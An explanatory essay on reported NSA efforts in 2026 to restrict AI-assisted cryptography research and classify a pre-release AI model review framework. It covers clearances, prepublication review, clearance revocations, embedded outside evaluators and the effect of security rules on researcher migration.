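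In its statement of 8 December, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The statement does not rule out such a request, because the agency could make one and still believe that it was not slowing technology as a whole.

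Reuters, The New York Times and Axios all reported the request, so the evidence that it was made is fairly strong, though they may have relied on some of the same sources. VandeHei at Axios was unsure whether every company had complied.

### The proposed clearance rule

The evidence for a clearance rule is weaker because it comes from the two people who spoke to Reuters. They said the NSA was considering whether to require clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. It was also considering limits on how far commercial users could go in using AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. The agency had shared its proposals with the companies.

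| Measure | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pause in AI cryptography research | In effect at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' sources |
| Restricted access to the findings | In force at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Stronger safeguards on models | OpenAI and Anthropic are adding them |
| Clearances for sensitive cryptography work | Reportedly under consideration |
| First look for the NSA at significant results | Reportedly under consideration |
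| Government limits on commercial users | Reportedly under consideration |

Reuters could not find out whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research* (Oreskovic, 2026) asks whether enforcement would fall to the NSA, which much of the industry distrusts, or to a more traditional regulator.

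The legal basis for classifying a company's research is also unclear. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, has produced for it or controls. A theorem that an Anthropic researcher proves on the company's computers does not obviously qualify. The government could bring such work under its control through a contract or other agreement, and the small team that the NSA reportedly wanted might be a step toward that. Otherwise it would probably need export controls or a new law. Restrictions on the spread of cryptography have traditionally come from the Commerce Department.

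Foreign researchers have the most to lose. One of Reuters' sources said that the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to see it. They could not then read the team's later results, correct an error in the write-up or use their own notes. A Limited Access Authorization probably would not cover this work. According to Geo News, companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict key research to American staff.

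American researchers would also face a long delay. If the NSA had imposed the rule on 8 December 2026 and a company had nominated its cryptographers the same day, their first Top Secret clearances would have come through, on average, around 8 August 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to have replaced the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems by then. Unless the government found a faster route, uncleared cryptographers would miss most of the period when their work could do the most good.

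### Whether secrecy would work

The first argument for control is that a mathematical method is easy to steal, because one person can memorise the main idea. A foreign government that learned it could use it to read messages intercepted years earlier. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. It is reasonable to vet the few people who know such a method, even if it is unclassified.

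In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, the day Reuters published its story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. He described encryption as a special case, so his remarks do not suggest that he would accept the same control over other AI research. In the remarks Reuters quoted, he did not say whether researchers should need clearances.

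Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the research that Americans cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large technology companies and other independent experts also believe controls on research would harm national security.

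Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, welcomes closer coordination with national security agencies and accepts that researchers should sometimes delay publishing a dangerous result (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she opposes slowing the research itself, because cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. She wrote two days before the clearance proposal became public, so she was not responding to it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, although her argument is common among cryptographers.

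Her distinction is useful because the NSA's reported ideas include both kinds. A first look at significant results would mainly affect disclosure. A clearance requirement would reduce the number of people who can do the research, and a pause would stop it.

Soghoian's objection depends on how soon others could make the same discoveries. Reuters mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The estimates are for models in general, and a particular discovery also takes skill and luck. But if Chinese researchers were 90 days behind in cryptography too, the pause of nearly two months at Anthropic would already have used up about two thirds of the company's lead. Secrecy would then protect a discovery for a few months at best. That could still be useful while banks and governments replace their systems, if the people who could help them are allowed to keep working.

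History gives some support to both sides. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised what was essentially RSA. The agency kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT reinvented it four years later. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, stayed secret for longer. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974 but kept quiet at the NSA's request, and nobody published it until around 1990. AI should make independent discovery faster, so RSA is probably the better guide, and secrets may now last less than four years.

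Reuters cites as a precedent the government's attempt in the 1990s to control the use and export of strong encryption. Exporters needed the kind of licence required for weapons, and the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would have given officials a way to decrypt calls. Federal investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program PGP had spread abroad, for three years before dropping the case in 1996. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code could be protected speech, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed most of the export rules in 2000.

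The 1990s controls on encryption software failed partly because the software was already available worldwide and businesses needed it for online trade. The new proposals concern methods of attack that few people know and ordinary businesses do not want to use, so they may be easier to enforce. But those earlier controls did not require American cryptographers to get clearances for mathematical research.

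An arrangement from the 1980s is closer to a first look. After a dispute between the NSA and university cryptographers, a group convened by the American Council on Education proposed in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. Some did, and the NSA occasionally asked for changes. Researchers did not need a clearance to take part, and they could still publish if they disagreed with the agency's advice.

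## Outside evaluators and critics under classified oversight

The academics who sent papers to the NSA in the 1980s could ignore its advice because they had no clearance to lose. Outsiders who want to check the government's classified AI tests are in a weaker position. They need a clearance to see the tests or the results, and getting one obliges them to secrecy for life. Officials can also revoke the clearance with little interference from the courts.

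### Who has seen the August 2026 framework

On 4 August 2026, White House officials met AI company staff to go through the government's new framework for reviewing models before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already read a draft and submitted joint comments, according to a Politico story relayed in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They persuaded officials not to interfere with A/B testing (comparing versions of a model) during development. No report mentions a university or outside evaluator getting the same chance to comment.

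Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Neither condition is clearly defined. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Employees' access is also limited, but it is unclear whether these are the company's employees or the government's. If they are the company's, safety researchers could lose access to their own model for up to 30 days shortly before release.

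Criticism of the secrecy has come from groups that rarely agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, said that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Fortune (2026) also quoted Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials also left most open-source developers out of the preview.

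The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and went to court on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group objects that technical experts outside the executive branch have no oversight of the process. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that they contain almost nothing except redactions and a few officials' names.

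On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of those records. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Officials argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and relied partly on the exemption for classified information. The government therefore seems to regard at least part of the framework as classified, which would prevent an evaluator without a clearance from reading the rules or the tests. Company staff discussed the framework with officials in August, so they either had clearances or saw only unclassified parts.

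Another 28 of the records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a covered frontier model before release. The government says the names come from the companies' confidential customer lists, which suggests most partners are businesses with networks to defend and few are evaluators or academics. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in early August and noted that officials had published no criteria for choosing them. There is no public evidence that METR, Apollo Research or any university is among them, but the withheld messages could show otherwise.

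Five Democratic senators asked in a letter of 3 August, released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, in what capacity and under what legal authority. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. No reply seems to be public. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) also asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

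The senators' question matters because Trump's order neither invites outside experts nor bans them. The NSA could clear a few academics and hire them as consultants, as agencies have done for decades in nuclear weapons work. If it has not done so, that is the officials' choice, not an unavoidable result of classifying the benchmark.

Members of Congress do not need clearances to see classified information, though their staff do, and the intelligence committees can question the NSA in private. But Hickok (2026) notes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Few members could judge the quality of a hacking test without expert help.

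An outside evaluator could help find errors in a classified benchmark. For example, a model might score well on a test of breaking into a network because someone accidentally left a password in a file. The score would suggest a dangerous ability that the model may not have. Researchers often find errors of this kind in public benchmarks, where anyone can read the tasks and repeat the test. In a classified benchmark, only the cleared people who work on it can catch them, and those people may have designed the tasks.

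### What secrecy protects

The case for keeping the tasks secret is strong. Hickok grants that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A foreign service that knew the tasks would also know what the NSA had overlooked, and could build a model or a hacking tool to exploit it. Campus Technology makes a similar point about criminals, who could use detailed tests of attack methods to improve their own systems.

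The case for secrecy is less convincing for the other things officials have withheld. De Mooy points out that US export rules have long included public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is inexact because, unlike key length, which is a single number, hacking ability has no agreed unit. Officials could still disclose the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

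A detailed report of test results might point attackers to a model's most useful skill, but a summary need not. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos. The NSA could likewise publish its findings while keeping the test tasks secret. Outsiders could then compare its conclusions with their own tests, though they still could not check how the NSA had reached them.

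### The duty to submit writing for review

Evaluators who get a clearance can see more information but are less free to discuss what they learn. Every clearance holder signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, which lasts for life unless the government releases the signer in writing. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must ask an official before they disclose it.

People with access to SCI sign a second, stricter agreement. It requires them to submit any writing, including fiction, that contains SCI, appears to contain it or describes activities related to it, and to wait for written permission before showing the text to anyone unauthorised. This process, called prepublication review, still applies after they leave the job. The CIA and the NSA have their own similar rules for former staff. If the NSA treats its AI benchmark as SCI, an academic who once helped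 with it might have to submit papers on AI-assisted hacking for the rest of her career.

The Supreme Court upheld prepublication review in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not argue that the book contained classified information, but the court let the government take all his earnings from it because he had broken his agreement.

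In *Edgar v. Haines*, five former officials challenged the prepublication review rules of four agencies, including the NSA. They argued that vague standards and the lack of firm deadlines gave reviewers too much power over speech. In 2021 a federal appeals court agreed that the five could sue but upheld the rules, finding them a reasonable way to protect secrets and clear enough to satisfy the Constitution. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. The ruling concerned the rules in general, so an author with the money and time to sue can still ask a court to examine a particular deletion.

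Under the SCI agreement, the government should reply within 30 working days, but it has sometimes taken far longer to review books. Mark Fallon, one of the five plaintiffs, was a counterterrorism investigator who wrote about the abuse of prisoners. The Defense Department took about eight months to review his manuscript and demanded 113 deletions. The CIA held a book by Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst and frequent critic of the agency, for around 11 months. These waits are probably not typical, because lawyers choose plaintiffs with striking stories. Agencies usually review short articles faster.

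Even a much shorter delay would be awkward in AI because companies replace their models quickly. An evaluator who wanted to object to a release decision would have at most the 30 days of the government review to do so, and the reviewers could take all of that time.

Some of the plaintiffs also said they had stayed away from certain subjects to avoid the process. It is hard to know how common this is, because nobody can count the articles that people decided not to write, and people who sue may resent the rules more than most. There is no study of self-censorship among cleared AI researchers, who are a small group and mostly new to the rules.

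Prepublication reviewers are supposed to remove secrets and leave opinions alone, and a cleared researcher can publish freely on work unrelated to classified information. But political appointees can interfere. In 2020 Ellen Knight, a career official, spent about four months reviewing the memoir of John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, and concluded that it no longer contained classified information. A political appointee then reviewed it and disagreed, and the government sued Bolton. Knight later said that officials had pressed her to help justify their case. The Justice Department dropped the suit in 2021, under a new president.

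A clearance can also make someone less useful in public debate. Like a company's cleared staff, an evaluator who has seen the NSA's results may know whether a critic is right but cannot say so publicly. If a government cleared its best-informed critics, it would get better criticism in private, but there might be less of it in public.

### How officials can take a clearance away

The leading case on losing a clearance is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of past convictions and a drinking problem, and he lost his job. He asked the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, to examine the Navy's reasons.

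The court held, by five votes to three, that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but not whether its judgement was sound. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance. He reasoned that deciding who might betray secrets is a prediction, and that the executive is better placed than an outside body to make it. Congress could provide for more review.

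Most courts have refused to question the reasons for a clearance decision, even when an employee alleges discrimination. They are more willing to consider a claim that officials violated the Constitution, for example by punishing someone for their opinions. The person must then prove the motive, which is difficult when the government controls the file.

The 1995 order that restricts clearances to citizens also gives some protection within the executive branch to people who lose a clearance. They are entitled to a written explanation, a lawyer at their own expense and an appeal to a senior panel. An agency head can skip these steps by certifying that they would damage national security.

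The best-known person to have a clearance revoked is J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War. In 1949 he chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, citing his past links with communists and his opposition to the bomb. A three-man board heard the case over four weeks the next spring. The FBI had bugged his conversations with his lawyers, and the commission's lawyer could use classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyer, who had no clearance, could not see.

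The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against him, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission upheld the decision four to one. Its majority relied on his associations and what it called defects of character, and denied that it was punishing him for his advice. His consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the government could have ended his access by not calling on him. In 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

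Officials had real grounds for concern about Oppenheimer, who had admitted lying to security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. But when officials put a real concern and a policy dispute in the same file, an adviser who disagrees with them cannot know which one will count. An AI evaluator with relatives in China and an unpopular opinion about a model could face the same uncertainty.

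### The revocations of 2025

President Trump was much more open about his motives. On 9 April 2025 he signed a memorandum revoking the clearance of Chris Krebs, the first director of CISA. Trump had dismissed Krebs in 2020 after he publicly rejected claims that fraud had decided the presidential election. In the memorandum, Trump accused Krebs of suppressing conservative views and denying that the election was "rigged and stolen".

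Trump also suspended the clearances of people at organisations connected with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. The company said fewer than ten of its staff had clearances and that it did not expect much effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later, saying he wanted to fight the matter outside the company.

The suspension of his colleagues' clearances is the more worrying part for outside evaluators. A professor who is willing to risk her own access by criticising the government may be less willing to risk her students' or co-workers'. A small nonprofit with five cleared people could lose its whole classified programme because one of them wrote an article, so its managers would have good reason to discourage it.

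Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the NSA who worked on AI, also lost his clearance. He was one of 37 current and former officials whose clearances Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, revoked in August 2025. She accused the group of abuses such as leaking or politicising intelligence, but did not explain in her public memorandum what Nguyen personally was supposed to have done.

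Courts have stopped some of these actions. In May 2025 Judge Beryl Howell struck down an order against the law firm Perkins Coie, including the instruction to suspend its lawyers' clearances. She held that *Egan* did not protect an order that punished a whole firm for its clients and views. In December Judge Amir Ali blocked the revocation of the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Ali found that the government had probably retaliated against Zaid and denied him due process, but his ruling still allowed it to revoke the clearance through the normal individual procedure.

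Both were trial judges, and the government appealed Howell's ruling. They also had unusually clear evidence, because Trump had publicly announced whom he was punishing and why. An official who quietly failed to renew an evaluator's contract would leave a court far less evidence. Krebs and SentinelOne do not seem to have challenged the April memorandum in court.

No outside AI evaluator is known to have lost a clearance for criticism, so the effect on this group is still a prediction. But the Krebs memorandum shows that the risk did not end in the 1950s, and that one example could be enough to make an evaluator cautious.

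### What a cleared whistleblower can do

Someone who sees wrongdoing in a classified programme can report it through prescribed channels to a supervisor, an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress. Since 2014 a federal statute has forbidden agencies to withdraw a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report. A whistleblower can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the decision. The panel can recommend a remedy, and compensation is capped at $300,000. The statute does not let the whistleblower challenge the decision in court.

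This protection has two gaps that matter for AI testing. It does not cover telling the press or the public, however serious the danger. It also covers only reports of certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. An evaluator who thinks the NSA has set its threshold too high may have only a technical disagreement, which might not qualify.

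The system also depends on independent inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general who sued. A cleared evaluator with a complaint would have to decide whether their replacements could resist pressure from the officials they investigate.

### Cleared scientists who contradicted the government

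Some outsiders have held clearances for decades and still told officials things they did not want to hear. The best example is JASON, a group of several dozen academic scientists, many of them physicists, that has advised the government since 1960. Most members work at their universities during the academic year and meet in the summer to study problems that agencies bring them, often using highly classified material.

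In 1966 JASON scientists examined the US bombing of North Vietnam and concluded that it had no measurable direct effect on the country's ability to support the war in the south. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara took the finding seriously, but the bombing continued for two more years. The scientists were independent enough to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but they could not use it in public debate. The public learned of the study in 1971, when newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war leaked by Daniel Ellsberg.

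JASON had more influence when the government released its findings. In 1995 it advised that the United States could maintain its nuclear weapons without even small test explosions, although Pentagon officials wanted to keep that option. A summary was public, and President Clinton endorsed a complete test ban that summer. In 2009 JASON found that engineers could extend the lives of existing warheads for decades with no expected loss of confidence in them. This weakened the case for new replacement warheads, and the directors of the weapons laboratories objected to parts of the analysis. Because the government had released an unclassified summary, members of Congress and outside experts could follow the dispute.

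Several features made this possible. JASON chooses its own members, so an agency cannot fill the group with friendly experts. The members have university posts, so if they lost their clearances they would lose interesting work but not their living. Several agencies use the group, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. But officials still choose most of the questions and decide how much of each answer to release.

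The arrangement has been fragile. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding JASON after the group refused to admit three people DARPA had proposed. Another Pentagon office took over the contract. The Pentagon ended that contract in 2019, and the nuclear weapons agency kept the group going. JASON survived both times because another part of the government valued its advice, but a body whose only client was the NSA might not find another sponsor.

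There is no public sign that the NSA has asked JASON or a similar group to check its AI benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a different kind of assessor: federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings, cleared staff and Pentagon contracts. They would examine the standards and models before the agencies made the final decision. Because AI companies do not fund these centres, they would have no stake in whether a particular model passed.

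The research centres depend on the government, though, and often on the same departments whose work they would be checking. An engineer there whose job requires a clearance has more to lose than a tenured professor who spends a few weeks a year with JASON. The centres would be well placed to find technical mistakes. A group that selects its own members would be a safer choice for a judgement that embarrassed the NSA, provided it could publish a summary.

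### Evaluators embedded in AI companies

While the NSA built its classified process, two AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* compares these staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

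OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| | Cleared adviser with SCI access | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
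|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Clearance, SCI approval and need-to-know | Company agreement | Company agreement with a set scope |
| Limits on publishing | Government review, for life | Narrow redactions, no company veto | Redactions and requests for delay |
| Risk from revealing secrets | Prosecution and loss of clearance | Presumably a legal claim and loss of access | Presumably a legal claim and loss of access |

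The embedded evaluators have a better chance of telling the public what they find. They can publish while a model is still in use, and the companies have said in advance what they may remove from the published work. The work does not require a clearance, so non-citizens could in principle do it, unless another export order like the one in June cut off their access.

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, however. A bank examiner has legal powers, and the bank cannot remove one for writing an unwelcome report, whereas METR has access to Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. A company that disliked an evaluator's conclusions could offer less access next time, and the evaluator would have no statement of reasons to answer and no inspector general to approach. The main deterrent is public embarrassment, which probably works better against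 a company that has advertised its openness than against an intelligence agency, whose outside advisers may be unable to say that they have lost access, or why.

The access a company gives outside evaluators also excludes classified information. If the NSA warned Anthropic about a new model and Anthropic delayed it, METR's staff, like the company's own uncleared researchers, would see the delay but not the reason for it.

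## Whether such rules drive researchers away

Researchers who cannot learn why the government held back a model can still do their ordinary work, but some may move to another country or another subject. Just Security warns that restricting foreign staff will push talent abroad. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that restricting academic exchange with China risks weakening the American talent base more than it harms China.

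No study seems to have examined whether clearance or nationality rules have made AI safety researchers leave, stay out or change subject. The closest evidence is about scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, and much of it comes from the life sciences.

### The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

The Department of Justice ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to counter espionage and the theft of technology. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, began asking universities about hundreds of scientists, mostly over undisclosed foreign support. Both programmes show how researchers respond when officials treat foreign ties as a security risk, although neither was a clearance rule and most of the scientists affected had no need for classified information.

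In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from a US institution and later from one abroad. They found 19,955 between 2010 and 2021, and the yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the research, *Reverse Brain Drain?*, reports that departures increased by 75% after the initiative began.

The initiative probably caused only part of that increase. Departures were already rising before 2018, the pandemic disrupted careers from 2020, and the growing population of Chinese scientists would produce more departures even at a constant rate. The destinations also suggest that China was becoming more attractive. The share of those leaving who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from about 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021. Moves there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to 1,760, while moves to other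 countries nearly doubled. But fear might also make people more inclined to go home, so the figures cannot fully separate the two causes.

Between December 2021 and March 2022, the team also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country, but 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. The preprint of *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) acknowledges that the respondents were a convenience sample. Worried scientists may have been more likely to reply, and many of those who had considered leaving may never do so.

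The answers about federal grants are more relevant to clearances. Among respondents who held them, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more grants, and engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to. Of the 445 people who intended to avoid grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on the forms. The clearance questionnaire asks far more about foreign contacts than a grant application does, so some of the same people would presumably avoid it too.

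*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) better isolates the effect of the NIH investigations by comparing two groups of US life scientists: 35,140 who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. The two groups followed similar trends until 2018. After that, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by about 2% relative to the second group's, and citations of those papers fell by about 10%. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic.

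The drop in citations could mean that the scientists did less important work or that other people became less willing to cite them. Evidence that the first group was more likely to leave the country was only suggestive, and few scientists in either group moved.

Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, several of whom had changed their research direction because they no longer wanted to work with institutions in China. Two said they had done their best research with Chinese colleagues. Citations fell about as much for non-Asian scientists as for Asian ones, so the effects of the investigations reached well beyond the ethnic group that felt most at risk. A clearance requirement could likewise lead American citizens to drop foreign collaborators, since adjudicators ask about them.

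### Students who went elsewhere

From 2016, ethnically Chinese students became less likely to choose a US university, relative to other students. *Building a Wall Around Science*, a working paper by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), examined the CVs of about 129,000 people who started doctorates in science and technology between 2008 and 2019. The drop was 3.5 percentage points, a 15% fall relative to the whole sample's US enrolment rate of 24%. Among those from the best-ranked universities, it was 5.7 points.

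These students mostly went to other English-speaking countries rather than to Chinese universities. Flynn and colleagues estimate that the United States lost about 5,760 Chinese doctoral students over four years. Ethnically Chinese students who earned a US degree became only 4% less likely to find their first job in the country. The tensions therefore seem to have deterred newcomers more than they drove out people already there.

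The data have weaknesses, since researchers chose whether to post their CVs and the team inferred ethnicity from names. The results can also shift as the team revises its methods. Fortune (2024) reported an earlier estimate that the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the US had fallen by up to 6%, while the estimate in the 2025 version is 8 to 11%.

The decline in enrolment began before most of the formal restrictions, and the wider effects extended to ethnically Chinese scientists from countries other than China. Applications and enrolments also fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility mattered more than any one rule. If they are right, a narrow clearance requirement might drive few people away if officials explained it calmly, while a threatening announcement could deter students even if no rule followed.

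### What is known about AI researchers

Evidence from computing is thinner. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counted 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at US universities and found that about half had entered US academia after 2018. The paper treats this as confirmation that tensions had damaged the careers of older professors. But the group had been growing by about 10% a year, which would double it in just over seven years, so about half would be newcomers even if nobody had left.

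The Carnegie study by Sheehan and Zhuang is more useful because it traced individuals. It found that 13 of 100 researchers left between 2019 and late 2025, or about two a year, though with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. The researchers had reasons to leave, including visa delays, searches of their devices at the border and the growing opportunity to do leading work in China. Many of those who stayed moved from universities to large technology companies. The study ended before the June 2026 export order, so it doesn't cover their reaction to it.

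Sheehan and Zhuang are less confident about the next generation. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of top AI conference authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, and the US share fell from 59% to 42%. More Chinese researchers seem to be staying in China from the start. That partly fits the finding on doctoral students, but those students went to other English-speaking countries. Chinese companies and universities may attract researchers more strongly in AI than in science generally.

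Later work suggests that return migration has continued to grow. According to Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, which summarises a 2026 working paper, the number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from abroad rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The count covers scientists who published in elite chemistry, physics and life science journals, not AI. About 83% of recent Chinese recipients of US science doctorates were still staying in the US, down from more than 90% in the early 2000s.

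The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS) describes a 2024 survey in which Chinese science and technology students in the United States were about evenly split between planning to stay and planning to go home. It contrasts this with an earlier stay rate of 87%, but students' plans often change when they get a job offer.

Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that more than a dozen prominent Chinese scientists left US posts for China in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the magazine that the shrinking supply of students may eventually matter more than these departures. She also said Silicon Valley often pays two or three times as much as Chinese technology companies, which helps explain why so many AI researchers stay.

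### The Manhattan Project and Qian Xuesen

Supporters of openness often point to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1940 US Army intelligence advised against employing two of the project's future leaders, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, on secret work. The government classed Fermi, an Italian citizen who did not become a US citizen until 1944, as an enemy alien from December 1941 until October 1942. Officials let him work anyway, and in December 1942 his team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor.

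From late 1943, Los Alamos also took in about two dozen scientists from the British mission, several of them refugees from Nazi Europe. Joseph Rotblat was still a Polish citizen and needed an exception to the rule that members of the mission be British. Otto Frisch had helped start the British bomb project partly because, as an enemy alien in Birmingham, he could not join the university's secret radar work and studied uranium instead.

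Admitting the British mission did serious harm because one member, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. He had become a British citizen in 1942, and the Americans relied on Britain's vetting of him. But Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also passed secrets from Los Alamos, were born in New York, so a rule that admitted only US citizens would have excluded Fuchs but not them.

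Qian Xuesen, a Chinese citizen and rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, also received a clearance under the wartime exceptions. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and went to Germany in 1945 to question the Nazis' rocket engineers. In 1949 he applied for US citizenship. The next year, the government accused him of having been a communist and withdrew his clearance.

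Qian then decided to return to China, but American officials detained him for two weeks and kept him in the United States for another five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him leave in 1955, during talks over Americans held in China. He later led China's missile programme, which tested its first home-built missile in 1960. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep Qian from leaving, later called the treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

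The delay did little to protect the United States because Qian's skill was worth more to China than any secrets he remembered. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) makes a similar argument about researchers who are refused a federal grant on security grounds. They still have their ideas and can look for money elsewhere, so the refusal can make a hostile state more likely to acquire those ideas.

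Each case shows what can happen, but not how often it does. Qian is famous because his later career was extraordinary, while people who lost clearances and stayed, as Oppenheimer did, are rarely mentioned in arguments about driving talent abroad. No one can know how China's missiles would have developed without Qian, since the Soviet Union supplied rockets and advisers in the late 1950s. Unlike an AI company in San Francisco, the Manhattan Project could recruit refugees who had strong personal reasons to want Germany defeated, and it could censor their mail and restrict their travel.

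The cases are more helpful for weighing mistakes. Wrongly admitting one person can do great harm, as with Fuchs, and so can wrongly excluding one, as with Qian. An agency is more likely to take the blame for a spy than for an excluded scientist who succeeds abroad years later, so officials have a reason to worry more about admitting the wrong person than about excluding the wrong one.

### Why researchers might accept the rules

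Many technical people already work under clearance rules. The nuclear weapons laboratories employ thousands of scientists and engineers, and the NSA is often described as the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States. The laboratories and the NSA recruit these people even though technology companies can usually pay more. But they have had decades to find citizens who like such work, and a nuclear weapons designer has few other possible employers, whereas an AI safety researcher who dislikes the conditions can easily find an unclassified job.

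Cleared work also offers information and influence that a researcher cannot get elsewhere. Someone who joined the NSA's testing programme could learn which attacks worry the government and might persuade officials to delay a dangerous model. That could strongly attract people who entered the field because they fear such models. It would appeal less to researchers who value open publication or distrust intelligence agencies.

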